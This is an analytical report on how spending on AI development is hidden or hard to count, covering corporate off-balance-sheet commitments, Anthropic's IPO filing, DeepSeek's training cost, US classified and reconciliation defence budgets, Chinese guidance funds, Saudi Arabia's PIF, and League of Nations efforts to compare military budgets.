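The BIS analysis calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing", meaning obligations that work like debt but mostly sit outside the company's balance sheet. The analysis, which presents its authors' views and not the bank's, is mainly concerned with financial stability. If a vehicle cannot refinance its loans or a lender calls on a guarantee, losses could spread to insurers, private credit funds and the banks that provide the vehicles with credit lines. The analysis does not estimate what developers spend on AI.

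The best-known total comes from a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Yamada (2026), in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn on opaque AI funding*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had $1.65 trillion of obligations outside their balance sheets. That was eight times as much as four years earlier, and more than the $1.35 trillion of debt on their balance sheets. Using the companies' latest financial statements, Nikkei mainly counted chips and servers ordered under long-term contracts but not yet received, and leases on data centres that were not yet operating. Some of the data are estimates.

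Meta's part of the total is about $420 billion. At the end of March, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $237.67 billion of contracts it could not cancel, which add up to $420.55 billion.

That sum shows that little of Nikkei's total involves special purpose vehicles. *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) places the money in vehicles of the kind Enron used to conceal debt before its collapse in 2001, but most of Meta's $420 billion consists of ordinary orders and leases. The Hyperion rent, if Nikkei included it, makes up about 3 percent. Orders and leases account for the whole $420 billion, so it excludes the $28 billion Hyperion guarantee and the bonds. Nikkei's total therefore can't be used to determine how much technology companies have borrowed through vehicles.

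The $1.65 trillion in commitments is spread over many years. Of Meta's $237.67 billion of contracts, $42.25 billion is due in the last nine months of 2026 and $47.65 billion in 2027, which leaves almost $148 billion for later years. Some of its leases won't begin until 2036, and the longest run for 30 years. Adding these commitments to annual capital expenditure would count some money twice, because servers on order this year become capital expenditure when they are bought next year.

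The totals grow quickly and vary by source. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the rating agency Moody's put the same five companies' leases not yet begun at $662 billion. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reported that by August Morgan Stanley had counted $1.1 trillion of these leases, plus $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments by those five companies and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. The purchase figure probably includes some double counting. If Google orders a server from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders the memory for it, both companies' commitments include the cost of the memory. The parties could also renegotiate these commitments, so some of the money may never be paid.

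Much of the capacity will serve customers. The companies rent computing to other businesses and use it for search, advertising and chatbots, and Meta's contracts also include consumer hardware such as headsets. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers' models. The share used to develop new models must be even smaller, because those developers also use some of their compute to serve customers.

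The companies disclose most of this money in the public notes to their accounts, so "hidden" is a poor description of it. Alphabet, for example, reported $42.6 billion of future data-centre leases in a footnote in 2025. David Gonzales, an analyst at Moody's, told Fortune that the leases are "yet to be on the balance sheet" rather than missing from it, because the companies have not yet received what they will pay for. Regulators can therefore learn much about a listed company's total commitments from the notes, but not which commitments are for AI development, because the notes group them by type of contract.

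### Developers that publish no accounts

A developer with no publicly traded shares or bonds generally doesn't have to publish even the notes to its accounts. Until recently this was true of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Before Anthropic's filing, the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, tried to reconstruct the company's obligations from other firms' documents. It found that a financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt had bought Google's chips and leased them to Anthropic. Broadcom had guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. The details were spread over four other companies' filings. Anthropic's $6.8 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave appeared in a press release but not in any of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator.

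On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the registration statement it needs to sell shares to the public. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the table of contractual obligations was still blank, as it had been in the first confidential draft and five amendments. A revision on November 2 filled in the table, which showed that Anthropic had committed to pay $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The table leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under agreements without a fixed amount.

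Anthropic disclosed one of the largest sets of commitments in the industry only days after a blank table, and it did so because it wanted to sell shares, not because an AI law required it. OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially and does not plan to list in 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing this year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but audited accounts that would show what the money paid for are not public.

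### Cloud credits

Some cloud companies invest in AI developers by giving them computing credits in return for shares or convertible notes. The developers use up the credits as they run the cloud companies' chips. Semafor reported in November 2023 that a significant part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI consisted of these credits.

Suppose a cloud company invests in an AI developer by giving it computing credits worth $3 billion at list prices, and the computing costs the cloud company $1.5 billion to provide. The developer's cash flow statement shows no payment for the computing. Its profit and loss account should show a $3 billion expense, spread over the period in which it uses the credits, or less if the credits are valued below list price. The cloud company's balance sheet shows a $3 billion investment in another business. Declared spending could therefore be zero, $1.5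 billion or $3 billion, depending on whether the reporting rule counts the developer's cash payments, the cloud company's cost or the list price.

Cash investments that return to the investor are easier to trace. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services. Google has promised Anthropic up to $40 billion and will receive about $114.5 billion for computing. Such deals, which critics call circular, can make demand for computing look stronger than it is. But if Amazon invests cash and Anthropic pays its cloud bill in cash, Anthropic's accounts record the spending as usual.

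According to capefearadvisors, Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing. If Anthropic uses that credit to pay for the computing, Amazon is lending the money used to pay Amazon. As with payment in shares, people could disagree about whether that money counts as "spent".

### One pool of chips for research and customers

Anthropic's IPO filing gives the best public view yet of how a leading developer divides its computing bill. The bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. According to the filing, $2.38 billion of that went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free access to Anthropic's Claude models took at most $640 million, and that at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, went to training, research and the company's own use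 of Claude.

Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool for all these purposes and doesn't disclose how it allocates the cost. The same chip might answer customers' questions in the afternoon and run an experiment at night, so the company has to decide how much of the chip's cost to assign to each. If a different method moved a tenth of the bill from research to customers, declared research spending would fall by about $900 million over six months, which is close to the full $1 billion trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording.

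Companies have reasons to prefer one way of dividing shared costs between research and serving customers over another. A firm that is about to sell shares gains from assigning more of the shared cost to research, because serving customers then looks cheaper and investors see a higher margin. Under a spending trigger, the same firm would gain from assigning more to serving customers, because its reported research spending would be lower. Nothing in the filing suggests that Anthropic chose its method for either reason, but two honest companies with identical operations could still report quite different research budgets.

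A developer's own use of its models is even harder to classify. When one of Anthropic's engineers asks Claude to write part of a training program, the chips do the same work as for a paying customer, but the purpose is to develop AI. The cost could be considerable. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Claude had written more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September. A rule that counts training but no other running of models would exclude this use.

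Computing costs are also rising fast enough to make annual declarations out of date before regulators receive them. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase of 329 percent. This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, of which roughly $9.8 billion fell in the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined. Even at the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need almost 23 years to spend the $895.4 billion it has committed.

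### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Declared training costs can omit far more than company accounts do. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, put the cost of training at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying the 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours used in training by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that its declared training cost covers only the model's official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on its design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries. DeepSeek was open about the exclusions, but many people who repeated the figure left them out and compared it with other companies' entire budgets.

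The rental price also leaves out the upfront cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which at full use would take about 57 days to supply 2.788 million chip-hours. If each chip cost $30,000, buying them would have cost $61 million, not counting servers, networking or a building. Charging for only 57 days of chip use is a sensible way to price one training run, but it gives little indication of how much money a company needs before it can start.

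Casper and colleagues also cite V3 as an example of misleadingly narrow accounting, but for a different reason. DeepSeek improved V3 by training it on the output of R1, a stronger reasoning model, and left R1's cost out of the total. They conclude that the real cost was much greater than $6 million. They are probably right, but R1 is weak evidence for it. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3's base model into the released version of R1 at only $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. V3 must have been trained on the output of an earlier version of R1, whose cost DeepSeek has not published. If that cost was similar, adding it would barely change the total. Research, staff and hardware costs matter much more.

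Some of that hardware may have come from an affiliate. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund, set up DeepSeek in 2023 and controls both. High-Flyer had already been buying chips for years. In 2021 it spent about 1 billion yuan ($155 million) on a cluster with roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. That is almost 28 times the declared cost of V3, though V3 was trained on newer chips.

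If High-Flyer lets DeepSeek use its machines without charge, this is an in-kind contribution from an affiliate, and DeepSeek's own accounts might not record it. If High-Flyer charges DeepSeek, the expense depends on a price the two companies set between themselves. Neither company publishes accounts that would show which of these happens, or whether DeepSeek owns most of its chips.

The most widely cited outside estimate of the hardware is from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. In January 2025 it estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800, and that capital expenditure on the servers was about $1.6 billion. It was more confident that the two companies had invested over $500 million in the chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed either amount. US export controls made the purchases hard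 to trace, and the companies may also have used the machines to serve users or for High-Flyer's trading.

The cost of developing DeepSeek's V3 lies somewhere between the declared $5.6 million and the $1.6 billion figure. The $5.6 million is the rental value of one successful training run, while the $1.6 billion, if it is right, is the price of equipment that lasts several years and supports many projects. Finding the actual cost would require DeepSeek's internal records.

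### How much research computing goes to the final run?

Other companies' figures give a rough idea of how much a final-run cost leaves out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI study, compares three developers' spending on computing for research and development with the cost of the runs that produced their released models.

| Developer | Period of spending | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
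|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending to list in Hong Kong in January 2026. The total for OpenAI, the only leading developer of the three, comes from Epoch AI, which relied on reports in The Information and The New York Times.

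Denain and Wu had to make their own estimates of what the final runs cost. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they divided the number of operations each model took to train by the number a chip usefully performs in an hour, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. They assumed that conventional training uses 15 to 35 percent of a chip's theoretical speed and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3. Under these assumptions, a model that took 10^24 operations would cost between about $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

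MiniMax's share also depends on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the cost of the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the share to about 12 percent, close to the other two, but this is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because the spending disclosed in its stock exchange prospectus covers computing services it bought from others but omits the cost of hardware it owns, which makes the total too small.

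If DeepSeek's final run used the same share of its research computing as these three developers' runs did, the declared cost of $5.6 million would imply total spending of $25 million to $58 million. This is several times the declared cost but still far below what SemiAnalysis thinks the hardware was worth. Perhaps DeepSeek experimented more than the others did, or many of the chips were used for something else.

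New York's original RAISE Act counted only final training runs, which could have left out most of a developer's spending on research computing. Based on the same shares, a developer that spent $100 million on final runs might have spent anywhere from $440 million to more than $1 billion on research computing in total. Three companies are too few to settle on a conversion rate, and OpenAI's figure is from 2024. Anthropic's filing now provides a research total for 2026, but the company has not published the cost of its final runs or the number of operations they took, so outsiders can't calculate its share with any confidence.

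## How much government AI spending lies outside the regular published budget?

No government publishes a total for its AI spending outside the regular budget. The Pentagon asked for $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems outside its regular budget for fiscal 2027, but Congress had approved none of it by early December 2026. The US also spends money on AI through secret programmes, but outsiders can't estimate how much. Estimates for China range from a few billion dollars a year to more than $50 billion, largely because they include different things.

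### The regular budget and the reconciliation request

Each year the president asks Congress for money, and the appropriations committees write bills granting it account by account. Accompanying documents divide most accounts into lines for particular programmes, so anyone can compare the request with the grant. Budget officials call money granted this way discretionary. Mandatory money comes from other laws and mostly pays for benefits such as Social Security, but Congress can use it for weapons too.

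Republicans have funded some defence spending through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some tax and spending bills by a simple majority. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, this provided roughly $150 billion in the previous budget cycle. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for another $350 billion this way, on top of $1.1 trillion in regular appropriations.

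The $350 billion is public, even though it is outside the regular budget. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists it item by item, with the account for each. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) These are the items for AI and autonomous systems:

| Item | Amount | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Drones, through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $53.6 billion | Research and development |
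| Government-owned AI computing, Office of the Secretary | $29.5 billion | Procurement |
| Government-owned AI computing, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2 billion | Procurement |
| The same agency's operating costs for AI computing | $12.3 billion | Operation and maintenance |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" | $2.4 billion | Research and development; details classified |
| Other AI projects | $0.5 billion | Research and development |

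Press reports give different sums for the autonomous warfare group. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a request of up to $54.6 billion, compared with $225.9 million the year before. MeriTalk reports that in October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of roughly $50 billion, evidently a rounded figure. A table by the Congressional Research Service (CRS) shows that the group would get $53.6 billion through reconciliation and $1 billion through regular appropriations, which add up to DefenseScoop's figure. The same table lists $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", which matches the largest part of the computing plan and shouldn't be added to it.

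The type of account does not reliably show what the money would buy. The drone money is all in a research account, but $16.9 billion of it would buy unmanned vehicles and $14.4 billion would pay for defences against enemy ones. Buying drones is not AI development, even if they run on AI software. None of the $46 billion for computing is in a research account, although some of it would pay for what the Pentagon calls a "strategic training core".

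Spending on AI development ranges from $5 billion to $53.4 billion, depending on which items are counted. The strictest count would include only the $4.5 billion of drone money labelled "collaborative autonomy" and the $0.5 billion for other AI projects. Adding the classified programme and all the computing gives the higher figure. The plan includes regional computing centres beside military commands and portable units for the field, which would presumably run models more than train them, but it doesn't divide the cost between training and running models.

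### What Congress had approved by December 2026

In the summer the House adopted a budget resolution by a two-vote margin, the first step towards a reconciliation bill. The resolution contained $60 billion for defence, and the Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November elections, as Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill*. The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee then said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). In early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation would probably not succeed. He still hoped to reach the same defence total through "different vehicles", as Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion* reports.

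Some of the money may move into the regular budget. A Senate bill would provide nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion as regular appropriations, including $3 billion more for the autonomous warfare group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The House Appropriations Committee would give the group $1 billion. In mid-November Congress was still working on the final bills and faced a December 11 shutdown deadline, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move 'Immediately' On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. The AI Arsenal is in a weaker position than the drones because the Pentagon requested no regular funding for it.

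If the bill had passed, its AI spending might have been harder to follow than the request's. The 2025 reconciliation law funded broad purposes and particular weapons instead of accounts, and CRS notes that it came without the usual statement matching each provision to a budget line. One provision gave $250 million for the "expansion of Cyber Command artificial intelligence lines of effort". The Pentagon had to decide afterwards which accounts would hold the money. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) included $113.3 billion of mandatory money in that year's budget. But nearly a year after the law passed, agencies had obligated only half of its defence money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Anyone adding up the government's AI spending for 2026 would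 have to decide whether to include money that had not been obligated.

The fiscal 2027 request includes $20 billion for the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which could finance AI suppliers in ways that later budgets would show only in part. The money would cover the expected cost of the office's loans, the only part of a loan that counts as an outlay. If that cost were 10 percent of the amount lent, $20 billion would support the full $200 billion of lending that a 2025 law allows.

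The other is $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which could buy stakes in AI hardware, among many other things. After the first year, returns and asset sales would finance the fund, so it would need no more appropriations. It would then be an ordinary extrabudgetary fund. The Pentagon lists the fund under "Major Equipment, OSD", the same budget line as the $29.5 billion of AI computing.

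### What official counts of federal AI spending leave out

The main official count of federal AI research spending comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme. A 2019 executive order required agencies to report their AI research consistently, so NITRD created a category for AI. It also asks agencies to identify AI research recorded under its other categories, such as robotics. The count covers non-defence research. According to an ExecutiveGov article on the government's 2020–2024 progress report, one year's request was $3.1 billion, including $1.9 billion for "Core AI".

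That count is a reasonable measure of civilian research, but readers could easily mistake it for total federal spending on AI. The Pentagon's plan for government-owned computing alone would cost almost 15 times as much. The count also omits intelligence agencies' secret research and AI software that civilian agencies buy for their own use.

In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's first inventory of AI projects contained 685. The inventory left out classified projects and those paid for from operation and maintenance accounts. GAO recommended that the Pentagon draw up a plan, with milestones, for completing the inventory.

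A count of AI spending that leaves out operation and maintenance accounts misses much of the AI software that the armed forces use. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, writes that military commands buy most of their AI software from those accounts, where it competes with training and repairs for money. His company sells such software and would benefit from the separate budget line he recommends, but his description of the accounts fits GAO's findings.

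Operation and maintenance is also the spending Congress controls least closely. The agreement on the fiscal 2026 defence bill, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, usually defines a "program, project, and activity" as a specific line in the budget documents. For operation and maintenance, the term covers an entire account, so an AI subscription is part of the same legal "program" as fuel and building repairs. If Congress funded the computing plan as requested, $12.3 billion of it would go into one of these accounts.

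The Pentagon could not produce a reliable total by adding up payments from its ledgers either. Newsroom America reports that the department has failed its ninth audit and hopes to pass in 2028. In past years auditors have mostly said that they lacked enough evidence to judge whether its financial statements were right, not that money had disappeared. Even the department's officials may therefore be unable to trace every payment to a project, which would make AI spending hard to count.

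### Secret spending inside the published total

Most classified US spending is inside the regular budget. Congress publishes the size of the account but puts the details in a classified annex. The fiscal 2026 agreement uses these annexes, along with public documents, to define the programmes that the bill funds. A secret AI project can therefore be authorised and included in the published total without the public knowing that it exists. Budget-based reporting would count the project's cost in that total but could not show what the money was spent on.

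The government also publishes two totals for intelligence. The National Intelligence Program pays for the whole CIA and for the strategic work of agencies such as the National Security Agency, while the Military Intelligence Program supports military operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the law requires the government to publish the total requested for the National Intelligence Program, but not a breakdown by agency or programme. The Pentagon publishes the military total voluntarily.

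*DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reports a request of $81.9 billion for fiscal 2027. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* reports a request of $50 billion for the military programme. Most of the combined $131.9 billion is already in the defence appropriations bill, so adding the total to the defence budget would count that part twice.

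These agencies are certainly spending money on AI. The House intelligence committee's authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 includes added investment in it, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. But readers can learn almost nothing about the amount from the published totals. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget* reports that Congress gave the military programme $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026. The new request is $19.1 billion higher, and the Pentagon's only explanation is that the money matches the secretary's strategic priorities. The increase alone could cover nineteen AI projects as large as the $1 billion trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law, or it could include none.

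The two totals also don't set an upper limit on secret AI spending. ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget* notes that other departments may carry out intelligence-related work that the figures don't capture. Secret weapons programmes that are not intelligence programmes can also fall outside both totals.

### How SFFAS 56 changes published accounts

Agencies also publish financial statements after the money has been spent, and a separate rule lets them change these statements to protect classified information. The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, which sets accounting rules for the US government, issued the rule in October 2018 as Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56 (SFFAS 56), *Classified Activities*.

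Suppose an agency has a net cost of $20 billion, including $3 billion for a secret AI model. Under the standard, it may move the $3 billion to another line, such as administration, as long as its net cost and net position stay the same. If a separate unit built the model, the agency may also move that unit to another organisation's statements. The agency would then show a net cost of $17 billion, and the other organisation's net cost would be $3 billion too high, but the government-wide total would still be right.

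The board can also issue interpretations that permit other changes, including ones that alter an agency's totals, and these interpretations may be classified. Every agency must state that accounting standards allow modifications to protect classified information, whether or not it has made any, so readers can't tell from this notice whether an agency's figures have been altered.

SFFAS 56 affects outsiders who rely on published accounts. It does not authorize spending or change what Congress appropriates or what officials must tell the intelligence committees. If an international agreement required governments to report AI spending from their published accounts, a US agency could comply with American accounting standards and still publish a figure that does not match its internal records.

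### What cleared legislators and auditors can see

The House and Senate intelligence committees receive classified justification books for each national intelligence programme. House members outside the committee can usually read the classified annex to the annual intelligence bill in a secure room, though they cannot repeat what they learn. The defence secretary normally reports to the defence committees every year on the most sensitive military projects, known as special access programmes. The secretary may waive the full report for some of these programmes and inform only each committee's chair and most senior minority member.

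Inspectors general, GAO staff and private auditors with security clearances can examine the original records behind the modified public statements. Their access varies by agency, and the CIA has traditionally given GAO little. Still, this access is a serious check on hidden money, because a project costing $3 billion would need a justification that someone outside the agency would usually have seen.

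A programme's total cost does not show how much was spent on AI development. If a satellite programme costs $4 billion and part of that pays for software to recognise objects in images, a committee aide with full access would still have to ask the agency for the software's share, and an agency that had never tracked it would have to estimate. Congress could require every classified programme to report AI development separately, and publish a single total each year, as it already does for national intelligence. Officials might object that the total would show rivals how quickly a secret effort was growing, and that objection would have some force if there were only one or two large projects.

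### China's guidance funds

In China, much of the state's money for AI is outside the budget because governments invest it rather than giving it out as grants. They mainly use guidance funds, which are investment funds that central or local governments set up to support favoured industries. The government puts in some of the capital and raises the rest from state companies, banks and private investors. The public budget may show the government's contribution, but not what the fund buys.

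A guidance fund can produce several figures that look like state AI spending. Suppose a province announces an AI fund:

| What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced target | 20 billion yuan |
| Capital raised so far | 8 billion yuan |
| Part of that capital from the province, state companies and state banks | 6 billion yuan |
| Part from the provincial budget | 2 billion yuan |
| Invested in AI developers so far | 3 billion yuan |
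| Spent by those developers on building models | 1 billion yuan |

A newspaper might report the first figure as the province's AI spending, although it is 20 times what developers have spent on models. Real differences are often large too. Luong, Arnold and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted 1,741 guidance funds by early 2020. The funds had a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion) but had raised only 4.76 trillion, about 43 percent. They invested in many industries besides AI.

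Adding fund sizes together can also count the same money more than once, because funds invest in each other. In 2024 China set up the third stage of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). In January 2025 that fund helped to create a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Adding the two sizes gives 404 billion yuan but counts the chip fund's contribution twice. If the AI fund then invests in a city's fund, which buys shares in a developer, a total of all three funds and the share purchase could count the same yuan four times.

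Local subsidies and spending by state companies are also largely outside the central budget. China's three big state telecom companies build AI computing centres with their own revenue and borrowing. Their listed arms publish accounts, so the money isn't secret, but the capital spending they report also covers ordinary telephone and internet services. Some cities give start-ups vouchers for computing. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. An in-kind contribution like this may appear only as lower revenue at a power company.

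Public budgets show only part of China's spending on military research. Some defence research appears in a civilian budget because a group of universities with close ties to the armed forces belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a civilian ministry. Other work takes place in military institutes that publish no project costs. The size of China's total military budget is also disputed, so estimating military AI spending as an assumed percentage of it would combine two uncertain figures.

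### Estimates of Chinese state funding for AI

The estimates measure different things, which explains much of the disagreement between them. In 2019 Acharya and Arnold, also at CSET, estimated that the Chinese government had spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018. They combined the budgets of known research programmes with assumptions about how much went to AI. Defence accounted for $300 million to $2.7 billion, a ninefold range, because the armed forces publish so little. Of all the estimates, Acharya and Arnold's comes closest to measuring AI development spending, but it is old and excludes most investment in companies.

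Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of CSET examined about 66,000 purchasing records that the armed forces had published in 2020. They found 343 AI contracts and estimated annual spending on AI systems at more than $1.6 billion. Their estimate leaves out secret contracts and research done inside military institutes, but it includes purchases of finished AI systems, which aren't AI development. The estimate is evidence that the armed forces were buying AI widely, but it can't simply be added to the research figure because some contracts might be in both.

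*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, a 2024 study by Beraja and colleagues, used records of individual investments to find that government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, though the amounts were probably higher in later years because guidance funds only became common in the 2010s. Counting completed investments avoids the inflated targets, but a firm may spend the money on sales staff or on a product that merely uses AI. A fund can also recover its money by selling its shares, which a research agency can't do with a grant.

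The largest annual figure is a 2025 forecast by Bank of America, which expected Chinese capital spending on AI to reach as much as $98 billion that year, with up to $56 billion from the government. The forecast covers data centres and other equipment, much of which serves customers. It also overlaps with the investment figures, because a data-centre company may buy its servers with money from a state fund.

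These estimates suggest a range of a few billion to some tens of billions of dollars a year, depending on whether equipment and company investments count. They don't support the trillion-dollar figures reached by adding up announced fund sizes. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say with confidence how much of this money goes into developing models, and officials in Beijing may not know either, because provinces and cities run so many of the funds.

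### Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund

A sovereign wealth fund can finance AI on a large scale without taking money from the annual budget. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund managed $913 billion in assets at the end of 2024. In 2025 it launched Humain, a company that builds data centres and develops Arabic language models. The fund draws on borrowing, its own earnings, and cash and state assets that the government transfers to it.

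In March 2024 the government transferred 8 percent of the oil company Aramco, worth about $164 billion at the time, to companies that the fund owns. No cash changed hands, so the transfer was not government spending. If the fund later borrows against those shares to buy chips for Humain, that purchase will also be outside the state budget. The fund publishes annual accounts, but their totals combine AI with football clubs, property and new cities.

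Aramco has also agreed to take a minority stake in Humain. Anyone adding up Saudi state spending on AI would have to count either what the fund and Aramco invest in Humain or what Humain spends, because including all three would count much of the money twice.

If Humain trained a model above California's computing threshold and sold it there, SB 53 would probably treat the company as a large developer from the start, even if it earned little itself, because the fund that controls it had revenue of about $110 billion in 2024.

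## What happened when states tried to limit or compare military budgets?

No general treaty has ever capped the great powers' military budgets. Governments seriously discussed such a cap at the League of Nations in 1932–33 and at the United Nations from 1973, but both times they ended up asking states to publish their spending instead. The League's experts worked out in detail how states can keep spending out of a declared budget. Germany soon paid for much of its rearmament by a method very similar to one the experts had described but never seen used.

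### The League's attempt to establish the totals

The Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 with delegations from sixty states. Its draft treaty would have limited each state's total yearly spending on its armed forces, partly because a state that limited only the number of its guns could spend the savings on better ones. In March the conference's commission on defence spending set up a Technical Committee, with members from twelve countries, to study how such a limit could work. Twenty-nine governments, which accounted for about 90 percent of the world's military spending, sent the committee all the documents it asked for. Thirty-one sent incomplete documents or none.

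The League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933) concluded that each state could draw up a total for its defence spending that was complete for practical purposes, and that an international body could use published accounts to check it quite accurately. The Italian and German members added a note that the margin of error was "not always negligible".

The committee was confident mainly because, in every country it examined fully except the Netherlands, the central government paid for 91 to 100 percent of defence spending, mostly through the defence ministries' own accounts. In the Netherlands, the Dutch East Indies paid for 62 percent.

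The committee also made the total easier to check by leaving out much of the spending that was hardest to classify. It counted peacetime spending on armed forces and on immediate preparations for mobilisation, but not spending that merely increased a country's capacity for war. Britain therefore did not have to declare its stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, nor did France have to declare its support for a shipping line. An AI rule that left out power stations and general-purpose data centres would also be easier to check, but would cover less of the spending that supports AI development.

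Within that definition, the committee counted payments instead of budgets or contracts, because every state recorded payments in its accounts and usually made them soon after delivery. Each government would enter its payments on a standard form, the Model Statement, and attach a reconciliation table tracing the figures to its national accounts. If officials split a line item between military and civil purposes, they would have to explain how. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report for AI developers that would work in much the same way.

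Some countries published their accounts far too late for this scheme. By 1932, Belgium's most recent published accounts covered 1919, and Romania's covered 1913–14. The committee thought that fourteen months after the end of the financial year was the earliest date by which every state could file audited figures.

### Funds, towns, gifts and unpaid goods

The committee went through the places outside the main defence accounts where military money might sit, and proposed a rule for each.

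| Where the money was | Share of the declared total | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Special funds | 17.2 percent in Yugoslavia, 6.5 percent or less elsewhere | Count what the fund spends, not what the budget pays into it |
| Local and regional bodies | 4 percent or less | Count it, with a government certificate if inspectors ask |
| Private gifts and bequests | Very small | Enter them in the state's accounts |
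| Goods and services supplied without payment | Unknown | Estimate the value and publish the basis |
| State arms factories with commercial accounts | Not a separate share | Charge the army actual cost and publish the factory's accounts |
| Subsidies through a bank or holding company | Unknown | The state declares them |

The rule for special funds prevents double counting. If a ministry paid 10 million francs into a fund and the fund spent 6 million on forts that year, the state would declare 6 million. The committee found only a few funds whose accounts were missing from the published state accounts, and no reason to think that any fund escaped the usual audit. But it relied on documents that governments chose to send, so it was unlikely to find a fund that a government wanted to hide.

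Secret funds got less attention. The conference had asked the parent commission to consider abolishing them, but the League of Nations' *Report of the National Defence Expenditure Commission to the General Commission* (1933) only lists this among the commission's tasks and does not discuss it further. The Technical Committee thought that inspectors could check a state's total without seeing secret documents, by using the audited accounts and asking for further details that were not secret. That can work when a secret payment is included in a published total, as most classified US spending is today, but not when the payment is missing from the accounts. Inspectors would have had little chance of discovering such an omission themselves, because the committee expected local investigations to be rare and did not want investigators to search a state's accounts for something to investigate.

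Local bodies spent little, but they could shift spending from one year to another. Some German towns built barracks at their own expense and rented them to the state, which charged the rent to its defence budget. When a town, company or individual built something for the armed forces and the state repaid the cost in instalments, the committee wanted the state to declare what was actually spent each year and prove the figure. Under that rule, Meta's Hyperion campus would be reported as about $27 billion during construction, instead of about $3 billion a year in rent from 2029. The committee admitted that inspectors would find such spending harder to check.

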